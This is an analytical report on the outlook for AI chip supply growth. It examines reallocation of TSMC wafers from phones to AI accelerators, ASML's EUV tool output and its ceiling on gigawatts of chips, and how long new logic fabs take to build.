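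Dean's estimates of chip supply were somewhat low. He expected the total computing power of the AI chips made each year to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.35 × 1.65), while Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the actual factor at about 2.5 since 2024. He also expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million. He was less accurate about when wafers would become the bottleneck. He expected that only after 2027, but in March 2026 SemiAnalysis already ranked TSMC's 3 nm wafers as the main constraint.

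The events of 2026 therefore weaken the case that growth stops before 2030, but not the case that it slows. Revenue and borrowing have both grown more than the case for a stop allowed for. But AI has also been using up the spare wafer capacity ahead of schedule, and Dean expected growth to slow once that capacity was gone.

### Six questions on which the views part

The table lists what must be true for each view to hold. Nesov wrote mainly about investment, so the entries in the last column on other subjects are what his argument implies.

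| Question | Output keeps compounding | Growth slows | Growth nearly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation: how much more capacity can AI take from phones and PCs? | Enough to bridge the gap until new fabs open | Little after the late 2020s | Irrelevant once orders fall |
| Equipment: how fast can toolmakers expand? | Much faster, once they trust the demand | Enough for 20% to 30% more chips a year | Faster than buyers need |
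| Plants: can chipmakers build ahead of demand? | Yes, by starting years early | Only partly, because investors wait for returns | They delay or cancel fabs |
| Memory: can it keep pace with logic? | Yes, because high prices pay for new fabs | It grows about as fast as other fabs | Prices collapse and building stops |
| Investment: can spending keep rising? | Yes, out of AI revenue | Yes, but more slowly | No, it peaks around 2029 |
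| Help from AI: can it speed up production? | Perhaps a lot, in factories and the wider economy | A little | Too late to prevent the fall |

**Reallocation** has the widest gap between estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four largest designers used about 10% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, while Todd puts AI's share of the most advanced capacity at about half in October 2026. The two figures cover different processes, and most accelerator families moved to 3 nm in between, but that may not explain the whole gap. If AI's share rises by 43% a year, as Dean's factors imply, reallocation would end, with AI using all of the capacity, in the early 2030s starting from Epoch AI's figure, or around 2028 starting from Todd's.

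Whether growth compounds or slows depends largely on equipment. Todd's 20% figure depends on how many machines ASML can deliver and how many wafers chipmakers get from each. Both Todd and those who argue that growth will compound expect very high AI revenue to loosen this limit, but they disagree about how much. New suppliers could also loosen it, and Dean thinks China might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines by around 2030.

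Fab construction matters less if tools are the tighter limit, because a finished fab can't make chips without them. But if tools become plentiful, the four to five years that Edelman and Ho allow for a new fab become the main delay. The dispute is then about whether companies will commit to new fabs before seeing returns on the previous ones.

**Memory** is the least studied of the six for the years after 2030. Dean's forecast for HBM ends in 2027, and his later factor of 1.3 is based on fab expansion in general. Sales figures are a poor guide to production, because in a shortage sales can double in a year mainly through higher prices, with only a modest increase in the number of chips. TechInsights' *Chip Observer*, a monthly industry analysis, forecasts that the chip market will pass $2 trillion in 2027, a year after passing $1 trillion, with memory among the products in shortest supply.

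The view that growth nearly stops differs from the other two in its assumptions about investment. A forecaster could accept every physical estimate behind the compounding view and still expect a plateau, because toolmakers and chipmakers expand only when somebody pays them to. Even with unlimited money, though, the compounding view would be wrong if ASML could support only 20% more chips each year.

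**Help from AI** could change the answers to the other five. Dean expected little from it by 2027, even in a scenario where AI automates much of AI research. He thought AI companies would put most of their automated research to other uses, so the average new chip would reach 2.4 times the efficiency of an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. Edelman and Ho mention robots that speed up construction and AI systems that improve project designs, but call both very speculative.

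## How much past growth came from taking capacity from phones and PCs

Moving leading-edge wafers from phones and PCs to AI chips can increase AI's supply only until AI chips use all of them, so the possible increase depends on AI's current share. If that share is 10%, reallocation can multiply AI's supply by ten at most. At 50% it can at most double the supply, and at 80% it can add at most a quarter.

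### What AI used in 2024 and 2025

Chipmakers do not publish how many wafers each customer gets, so Epoch AI estimated the numbers for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It started from sales of each accelerator and worked back to the quarter in which the parts were made (*Methodology*). It added chips made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s stranded by American export controls in 2025. It then converted chips into wafers, using the size of each die and the proportion of dies and packages that work.

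Finally, they divided by total supply. For logic, they used the wafer counts inferred from TSMC's revenue, assuming $20,000 a wafer at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm, and added about a tenth for other manufacturers. For packaging, they used analysts' counts of CoWoS capacity at the end of each year, and for memory, the dollar value of the HBM market.

By these estimates, the four companies used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. They also used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of leading-edge logic, up from 7.1%. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined.

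Roughly speaking, a little over half of the increase in the four companies' use of leading-edge logic wafers from 2024 to 2025 came from their higher share of those wafers. Their use rose from about 180,000 wafers to 380,000, but with a constant share it would have risen to only about 270,000. New AI computing power was growing about 2.5-fold a year in this period. Without the 1.4-fold rise in share, and with everything else equal, it would have grown about 1.8-fold a year.

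Phones and PCs did not lose wafers. World output at 3 nm and 5 nm rose by about 1.3 million wafers, of which the four AI designers took about 200,000. All other customers together got about 50% more wafers than in 2024. AI took a larger share of the new supply. Some of that supply probably came from filling partly idle lines, which is a one-time gain. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) attributes the company's higher profit margin in 2025 partly to fuller use of its capacity.

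TSMC's figures suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 10% may be low. The company said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or roughly $22 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic and $8.3 billion on CoWoS, a total of $15.3 billion. Some of the difference may come from designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. If the whole difference were spending on logic, AI's share of leading-edge logic in 2025 would be closer to 20%.

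Epoch AI has also published differing figures for packaging. One page puts the four companies' share of CoWoS capacity in 2025 at over 90%, while a later article puts it at 80% to 85%. The lower figure covers only the months after the shortage at the start of 2025, and the average for the whole year was 87%. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from timing. The older estimate used a supply year that began and ended about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had fewer packaging lines, so its total was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with the roughly 640,000 that the newer figures imply. With the same demand, that difference alone would raise the share from 87% to about 92%. In March 2026, Epoch AI also cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*, which would explain more of the gap if the older page used the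 higher number. A similar change in timing accounts for most of the difference between the older estimate of 12% for logic and the newer one of 10%.

Whether the figure is 87% or 92% makes little difference to growth after 2030. In either case, AI could gain at most about 15% more packaging capacity by displacing other users, some of which are AI companies that Epoch AI does not track.

### The move to 3 nm in 2026

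AI's share of logic has risen quickly since then. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers that year and 86% in 2027. Their count includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres, which Epoch AI leaves out, but the change is still large. According to Patel, Apple took the vast majority of 3 nm wafers in 2025.

AI's share of 3 nm wafers overstates how much AI is displacing other customers, because phone makers are moving to 2 nm, partly by choice. TrendForce reports that 2 nm capacity was 30,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and could reach nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC has also been converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, which increases the supply of wafers for AI chips without adding much to total leading-edge capacity.

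By a rough estimate, AI accounted for between 37% and 49% of TSMC's combined revenue from 2 nm, 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 2 nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 3 nm 33% and 5 nm 28% (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). The estimate assumes that AI took 60% of the 3 nm revenue, almost none at 2 nm, and between a fifth and a half at 5 nm, the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The range for 5 nm is a guess, but the result is not far from Benjamin Todd's estimate of around half. Most of the gap between Todd's figure and Epoch AI's 10% could therefore come from the extra year, the move to 3 nm and the wider range of chips counted.

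Phones still seem to have lost little capacity in absolute terms by mid-2026. Their share of TSMC's revenue fell from 29% in 2025 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But total revenue had grown so much that phones brought in about $8.8 billion that quarter, the same as in an average quarter of 2025. Quarterly revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, rose from about $18 billion to $27 billion over the same period. Revenue is an imperfect measure of wafer use, since a phone maker that moves to a newer process pays more per wafer.

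### What happens to growth when the share stops rising

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI's share of leading-edge logic rises from 12% to 60% over five years. That is a fivefold increase, or a factor of 1.38 a year. Suppose also that total wafer capacity grows by 20% a year and computing power per wafer by 30%. The computing power produced each year then grows by a factor of

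*1.38 × 1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 2.15*

When the share stops at 60%, the first factor becomes 1 and growth drops to 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, even though chipmakers are still adding capacity at the same rate. Growth in the number of wafers going to AI drops more steeply, from 66% a year to 20%.

The table shows yearly growth before the share stops rising, for different final shares and times to reach them. Growth afterwards is 1.56 in every case.

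| Final AI share of logic | Reached in 3 years | Reached in 5 years | Reached in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.33 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| 60% | 2.67 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 2.94 | 2.28 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 3.16 | 2.38 | 2.03 |

Faster reallocation produces chips sooner but does not increase the yearly output eventually reached. With a final share of 60%, yearly output after eight years is about 175 times its starting level whether the share took three years to rise or eight. If it took three, output grows faster at first and then slows more sharply. A forecaster who looked only at those three years would see output multiply by 2.67 a year and might extend that rate into the 2030s, although the rate that could continue was 1.56.

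In practice the share would probably level off gradually as the remaining customers became harder to outbid, so growth would decline over several years rather than in one.

### When AI's share of logic reaches its limit

In January 2026 TSMC forecast that between 2024 and 2029 its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year, and its total revenue by about 25% a year. At those rates, accelerators' share of revenue would also grow by about 25% a year (1.57/1.25), so the rising share would contribute about as much to AI revenue growth as TSMC's overall expansion. If accelerators made up 18% of revenue in 2025, they would reach about 45% in 2029. Their share of leading-edge logic would be well over half, because TSMC's total revenue includes older processes that accelerators hardly use.

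The growth rates for AI and total revenue both now look too low. In July TSMC's C.C. Wei called AI growth "stronger than what we said before" but declined to give a new number. By October the company expected total revenue to rise by about 44% in 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. Faster AI growth brings the limit closer, but is offset at least partly by faster growth in total revenue.

Patel argued in March 2026 that AI chips had already taken all the capacity they could from phones and PCs. This is hard to reconcile with his own firm's model, in which AI's share of 3 nm wafers rises by another 26 percentage points in 2027. But he is right that not much remains. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all of those wafers would be enough for at most about 8 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

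The practical limit is also below 100%. AI data centres also need ordinary processors, and Patel says TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to those because it considers that business more stable than AI accelerators. Phone makers have also helped pay for new processes. Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025 (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, *Apple-TSMC*, 2026). A chipmaker that drove such customers away would depend on AI companies to fund each new process from the start. AI's share could even fall temporarily when a new process arrives. MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026) reports that Apple is likely to take less of the early output at 2 nm than it did on earlier processes, but that SemiAnalysis expects Apple's position to strengthen again at A14, due in 2028.

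These considerations suggest that AI will reach the limit of the logic capacity it can take from phones and PCs around 2028 to 2030, so further shifts would add little to growth after that. If AI had 80% of leading-edge logic in 2030 and 95% in 2035, the rising share would add about 3.5% a year to growth. A rise from 50% to 90% would add about 12% a year. The larger gains of the mid-2020s were possible because AI started from a small share.

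### What packaging and memory suggest about growth after the limit

Packaging is evidence that output can keep growing quickly after AI has taken nearly all of it. The four designers' share of CoWoS fell during 2025, but they got far more capacity because TSMC built new lines. TrendForce quotes a TSMC executive as saying that capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years. Based on the midpoints of the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI used, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and was expected to grow 1.4-fold in 2026. So construction replaced reallocation as the source of growth, but growth has slowed as the base has become larger. In July 2026 Wei said packaging supply was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

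Logic is unlikely to repeat this record, because it costs much more to expand. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, of which 70% to 80% goes to advanced processes. Another 10% to 20% covers packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Adding capacity for a thousand wafers per month also costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. Leading-edge logic output grew by about half in 2025, so rapid growth is possible, but idle lines contributed to that increase.

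AI was already the main customer for HBM, as it was for packaging, but much of HBM's growth came from reallocating capacity further up the supply chain. Chiam and colleagues report that HBM is absorbing most of the new DRAM wafer capacity and crowding out ordinary memory. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The four American designers' spending on HBM grew faster, by a factor of 2.6, partly because export controls removed Chinese buyers.

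There is more capacity left to reallocate in DRAM than in logic. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Since each bit of HBM takes three to four times the wafer area, this corresponds to roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. In principle, HBM could get about four times as many wafers with no new fab. AI would gain less, because its servers also use ordinary DRAM, and each of Nvidia's new Vera processors comes with three times as much of it as its predecessor.

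A wafer also yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of the DRAM used in consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of those devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Switching the same wafers to HBM would raise its supply by only about 20% to 27%. Reallocation could therefore support memory growth for longer than logic growth, perhaps into the early 2030s, but that would not raise accelerator output if logic were the scarcer input.

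## How many lithography machines can be built

Once AI chips use most leading-edge wafers, further growth requires new production lines, and every new line needs EUV tools. ASML expected to ship about 65 EUV tools in 2026. Patel forecasts that these tools will limit AI chip production by 2028 or 2029, based on a short calculation whose inputs are mostly uncertain. Some changes to those inputs change the result substantially.

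### What an EUV tool does

An EUV tool prints the finest patterns on a chip, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the tool has to focus it with mirrors.

Patel divides the tool into four main parts. The light source, made by ASML's San Diego subsidiary Cymer, releases droplets of tin and hits each with a laser three times. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light. The optics, which come mainly from Zeiss, consist of about 18 mirrors, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small defect or an error in curvature can ruin the pattern. The other two parts are stages that move the mask and the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity while the light scans one field of the wafer, then stop and move to the next.

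A tool repeats this dozens of times to cover a wafer, and exposing the whole wafer once counts as one EUV pass. Each new pattern has to line up with the one below it to within about 3 nanometres, so each moving part must be accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then puts it back together and tests it again. Patel says this takes many months.

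### Why the suppliers expand slowly

Building 65 tools a year, at 18 mirrors per tool, takes about 1,200 mirrors. That is too few for mass production, and Patel describes the work as artisanal. ASML cannot double its output just by adding assembly halls, because Zeiss has few trained specialists and both Zeiss and Cymer depend on long supply chains.

Suppliers are also cautious about demand, and they have misjudged it before. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) recalls that ASML could meet only about half of the demand for its machines at the peak of the Covid boom. The company then prepared an expansion that it could start when needed, and it is now carrying it out. In 2025 it planned for weaker demand for immersion machines, an older type of lithography tool that prints through a film of water. It then had to speed production up again, and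 expected to ship only about as many in 2026 as the year before.

Patel thinks ASML's suppliers see going from 60 to 100 tools a year as a large response to AI, when buyers would need a couple of hundred. Buyers could easily pay more for the tools, and there are signs that ASML will now charge more. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2026 that the market gave the company more flexibility on pricing and that it was using that flexibility, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Higher prices would give ASML and its suppliers more reason to expand, though long lead times would delay the effect.

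### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel starts with the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 55,000 wafers at 3 nm take 20 passes each, or 1.1 million. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies about five passes for each of those. He assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, it therefore completes

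*75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes*

A gigawatt then takes 2,000,000 / 591,000, or about 3.4 tools working for a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

He estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. He expected ASML to add 70 that year, 80 in 2027, and slightly more each year after that, with a little over 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used for AI. Sam Altman's target of a gigawatt a week would require about a quarter of them.

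The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, without rounding | 207 |
| 60% of tool time serves AI | 124 |
| 640 tools work through 2030 on average | 189 |
| Memory wafers take eight passes, not five | 165 |
| Half the tools are 50% faster | 259 |
| All the tools are 50% faster | 310 |

**AI's share of the tools** greatly affects how many AI chips can be made, and Patel says AI will not get all of them. By his arithmetic, the 250 to 300 tools of early 2026 could already make 74 to 89 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, but TSMC's entire 3 nm output in 2025 would have been enough for only about 23 gigawatts. Even at 20 passes per wafer, all of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that year, by Epoch AI's count, would have needed only about 115 tools. The other tools must have been making memory, operating at Samsung or Intel, developing new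 processes, or running below 75 wafers an hour. To the extent that this continues, output in 2030 will fall short of the ceiling.

The calculation also counts tools that ASML ships late in 2030 as if they had run all year. If about 600 tools are in place at the start of the year and 700 at the end, the average is 650, and the months needed to reassemble new tools reduce it further.

The number of passes per wafer is likely to rise. ASML (2026) reports that demand for advanced logic and memory is speeding up its customers' expansion, and its managers told investors that newer generations of both need more lithography. Memory makers are replacing several exposures on older machines with a single EUV exposure, which saves money but uses more EUV time.

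Higher **throughput**, by contrast, would increase output. Patel left out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple, though he mentioned that light-source power would rise from 500 to 1,000 watts. More light lets a tool expose each field faster, and ASML expects the 1,000-watt source to raise throughput by about 50% by 2030. New tools would benefit first. In a July video interview published by ASML (2026), Dassen said that owners can speed up older tools with upgrades, many of which are software and take little machine time.

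If half the tools become 50% faster and AI gets 60% of tool time, the result is about 155 gigawatts a year. Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts is therefore reasonable as a rough ceiling but high as a forecast. Even 155 gigawatts would be several times the industry's 2026 output, so the number of EUV tools leaves a lot of room for growth up to 2030, provided that AI can get most of them.

### What ASML planned in 2026

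ASML raised its plans several times during the year. In ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026), from April, the company planned at least 60 EUV tools for 2026, and it thought it could make at least 80 in 2027. In July ASML raised the 2026 figure to around 65, planned 30% more for 2027, and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028. This gives about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. (These are the standard "low-NA" tools. ASML also makes a newer type, High-NA, in much smaller numbers.)

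So ASML may reach in 2028 the output that Patel, four months earlier, had expected only by 2030 and only with aggressive expansion. But ASML was still investigating the 2028 increase. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported it as a pledge for both years, which was firmer than ASML's own wording. It also said the plan allowed for the needs of Terafab, the chip plant Elon Musk is building in Texas.

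By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that the company's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028 on (Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026)). JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen reported that ASML was examining how to make more than 110 EUV tools in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

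Much of the increase comes from building tools faster. A tool used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's cleanrooms, and Dassen wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less. That alone would let the same space produce 38% to 47% more tools. ASML is also converting cleanroom space from research to production, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand outstrips*. Two 30% increases compound to 69%, and Fouquet told investors that ASML could achieve both in its existing buildings.

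These gains are hard to repeat because ASML can't keep cutting six weeks from the build time and will run out of research space to convert. Growth in the 2030s will depend more on new buildings and on suppliers' capacity. ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, more than four years before 2031, so floor space is unlikely to be the main obstacle by then. The supply of Zeiss's mirrors could be, because making them depends on specialists and equipment that a new assembly hall does not provide.

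Counting tools also understates how much wafer capacity ASML is adding. Dassen said that shipping 30% more tools in 2027 than in 2026 would add about 45% more capacity than the 2026 tools did, because ASML will have stopped building its oldest current model. The average tool shipped in 2027 should therefore have about 12% more capacity than one shipped in 2026. The total capacity of all tools in use grows more slowly than the capacity added each year.

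Customers are also ordering further ahead. In July ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028, and by October some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and even 2030. This helps answer Patel's complaint that suppliers do not believe AI companies' forecasts, but the interest in 2029 and 2030 is not binding, and no orders or interest extend past 2030. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook in June 2027.

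### How fast the installed base can grow after 2030

EUV tools accumulate, as chips in data centres do, so the installed base (all the tools in use) can keep growing even if yearly shipments do not. If 700 tools are in use at the end of 2030 and 110 more ship each year, the installed base grows by 16% in 2031 but by only 10% in 2035, when it reaches 1,250. Growth over the five years averages about 12% a year. Growing by 30% a year instead would take 210 new tools in 2031, 273 in 2032 and 600 in 2035. At 18 mirrors per tool, Zeiss and its partners would have to make nearly 11,000 mirrors in 2035, about nine times as many as in 2026.

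The next table covers the cases in between. Each row starts with 700 tools and 110 shipments in 2030. The last column adds an assumed 5% yearly gain in throughput across all tools.

| Growth in yearly shipments after 2030 | Tools shipped in 2035 | Installed base, end of 2035 | Average growth in tools | With faster tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 1,250 | 12% | 18% |
| 10% | 177 | 1,439 | 16% | 21% |
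| 20% | 274 | 1,682 | 19% | 25% |
| 30% | 408 | 1,993 | 23% | 29% |

The 5% assumes that owners upgrade their older tools. If the average tool is 20% faster than today's at the end of 2030, and every tool has gained the full 50% by 2035, average throughput rises by a little under 5% a year. If only new tools are faster and shipments stay at 110, the gain is about 2% a year. ASML might find further improvements beyond the 1,000-watt source. But if each wafer needs more passes, they will use up some of the extra speed, so the last column is somewhat optimistic.

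Retirements matter less. According to Patel, tools from around 2020, when EUV entered mass production, should still be working in 2030. If chipmakers retired 20 tools a year after 2030 and ASML kept shipping 110 a year, the number of tools would grow by about 10% a year on average instead of 12%. Retirements would reduce capacity by a smaller share than they reduce the number of tools, because the oldest tools are the slowest.

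High-NA tools could reduce the number of passes. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A wider cone prints finer detail, so one High-NA pass can replace two or more on other machines. Intel has begun using these tools for some layers of its Panther Lake processors, with yields matching those of standard EUV tools (ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026)). The trade magazine Bits&Chips reported in September 2026 that TSMC was adopting High-NA and that Samsung would use it to make DRAM from 2028.

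It is too early to count on a large gain from High-NA tools. ASML sold only one in the second quarter of 2026, and Fouquet said the technology would cost less than the alternatives only once it was as mature as the standard tools. High-NA tools also expose a field only half as large, which is awkward for dies as big as Rubin's. They need mirrors and specialists as well, so building many of them could leave fewer of both for standard tools.

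The assumption of 110 shipments in 2030 matters more than any of these adjustments. If ASML stops expanding after 2028, yearly growth in the installed base falls from about 26% in 2028 to 17% in 2030. If ASML instead keeps raising output by 30% a year, it would ship 143 tools in 2029 and 186 in 2030. The installed base would then reach about 865 at the end of 2030, and shipments of 242 in 2031 would increase it by 28%. Growth near 30% in the early 2030s is therefore arithmetically possible, but ASML and Zeiss would have to begin the necessary expansion well before 2030.

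Benjamin Todd's estimate that ASML's machines could support 20% growth in chip production looks moderate. It requires shipments to grow by just under 10% a year after 2030 if tools get faster as assumed, and by a little over 20% if they do not. Romeo Dean's median of 30% is much more demanding, since ASML would have to increase shipments from 110 tools in 2030 to more than 400 in 2035 even with the faster tools. ASML's plans for 2026 to 2028 show that it can expand by 30% for two years when customers order early, but much of that growth comes from better use of its existing buildings. Growth of about 15% to 25% a year therefore seems more likely in the early 2030s than continued growth of 30%.

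Another supplier of EUV machines could change this, but no company is close to becoming one. Patel and Dean both think China might have some EUV machines of its own by around 2030. Export controls already prevent ASML from selling EUV machines there, so Chinese machines would mainly increase China's chip output rather than TSMC's.

### Other equipment

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a longer wavelength, print the layers that do not need EUV. The most advanced are immersion machines, and ASML plans to increase their production at the same rate as EUV, from about 130 in 2026 to nearly 170 in 2027 and perhaps 220 in 2028. On those plans, immersion machines would not limit growth more than EUV machines would.

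Chipmakers also need machines to deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA are among the main suppliers. Chipmakers can choose between suppliers for many of these steps, and none of the machines is as hard to build as an EUV tool, so this equipment is less likely to limit chip production for a whole decade.

Tool supply can still cause delays when orders jump. TSMC reported that its forecast of tool purchases had nearly doubled within months. Toolmakers that had hired staff and ordered parts for the earlier forecast cannot meet the new one at once, and a fab missing one type of machine cannot run at full capacity. For the 2030s, the larger risk is that chipmakers' forecasts fall again just as toolmakers finish expanding, which would make toolmakers slower to respond the next time orders rise.

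## How fast TSMC, Samsung and Intel can add logic fabs

A new EUV tool needs a cleanroom and engineers to run it before it can make chips. If ASML's tools allow capacity to grow 15% to 25% a year in the early 2030s, chipmakers will have to finish enough fabs to match that growth. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, is building faster than it ever has, but to keep capacity growing at a constant percentage, it would have to build faster each year.

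### From bare land to full output

A chipmaker first needs a large plot with little ground vibration and a dependable supply of water and electricity. In the United States, permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

Builders then put up the shell and fit it out as a cleanroom. According to Semiconductor Digest, a big fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to utilities and process supplies. Making these roughly 100,000 connections takes many experienced pipefitters and electricians.

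Equipment makes up over 80% of a fab's total cost, according to *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* by Exyte, a company that builds fabs. A chipmaker unsure about demand can therefore build fab shells early and delay buying most of the equipment.

Engineers next install and calibrate the tools, then qualify the new fab by running test wafers until its chips are as good as those from existing fabs. TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, so fitting out and qualifying the fab will take about 15 months or more.

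A fab is still well short of full output when it starts volume production. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

### Why estimates range from under two years to seven

Published lead times for new fabs differ mainly because they start and end at different stages of the project. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, or 1.6 to 2.1 years. These figures exclude the time spent getting permits before construction and increasing output after production starts. VerWey also gives two to four years as the typical time to build a fab.

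Wei's two stages add up to three to five years, the same range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) also gives three to five years, but includes the time toolmakers need to build the equipment. In July 2026 Wei gave a figure of five to seven years, which includes developing the manufacturing process.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
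|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, regional averages | Construction begins | First production | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Exyte, Taiwan | Design and permits | Builders hand over the fab | 1.6 |
| Semiconductor Digest, United States | Design and permits | First wafers | 3.2 |
| TSMC, April 2026 | Construction begins | Full output | 3 to 5 |
| TSMC, July 2026 | Process development begins | Full output | 5 to 7 |

The three to five years to full output is the most useful of these figures for forecasting chip output. For a fab to run at full capacity in 2031, a chipmaker must decide to build it between 2026 and 2028, or earlier if permits are slow. Chipmakers will therefore decide much of the early 2030s' capacity within the next two years.

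Location greatly affects how long a fab takes to build. In the 2010s, new American fabs took an average of 918 days from groundbreaking to production, up from 665 in the 1990s, while Taiwanese fabs took 642. Size seems to matter much less. For fabs designed to make at least 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey's regional averages are between 655 and 731 days, close to the average for all fabs, which supports the idea that lead times stop lengthening at some point as fabs get larger.

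### TSMC's building programme

In September 2026 Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's operating chiefs, said the company was building 25 fabs and packaging plants that year, 13 of them in Taiwan. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) puts the usual number at five or six a year.

That probably exaggerates the change, because a plant under construction in 2026 may not open until 2028. If each plant takes two to three years to build, 25 projects at once would mean about 8 to 12 openings a year. TSMC's own figures, in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, fit this rate better. In 2025 and 2026, the company built or converted nine fab phases (sections of a larger fab site) a year, roughly double its earlier average of four.

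By October, Wei said nearly 20 fabs were under way, according to 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026). 张 reports that TSMC plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, including packaging plants, and five or six abroad. The lower total may reflect a different way of counting phases.

TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its planned size, but several of its new fabs will make 3 nm wafers. It is building one in Tainan for the first half of 2027, equipping the second Arizona fab for the third quarter, and preparing another in Kumamoto, Japan, for 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that on October 15 TSMC added a further Tainan fab, due to start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has not disclosed that fab's capacity.

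The new Tainan fab would start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement, which is very fast. TSMC already has 20 plants in the city, so it has suppliers, staff and builders nearby. A fab can take much longer when plans change, as in Kumamoto. Construction of a planned 7 nm-class fab was under way there in January 2025 but then stalled, and TSMC has since switched the plan to 3 nm.

Arizona is TSMC's largest foreign project. By the start of 2026 the company had committed $65 billion for three fabs there and pledged another $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to Focus Taiwan. In July it added $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more plants, including packaging plants.

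TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes 4 nm chips, and the company is building the third and fourth for 2 nm and A16, a 2 nm variant that feeds power in from the back of the wafer. But Wei gave no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, saying the timing would depend on the market and customers. The pledge shows that TSMC will have land and plans for the 2030s, but it is little help in estimating capacity in any particular year. TSMC has also sent a team to assess sites in Texas.

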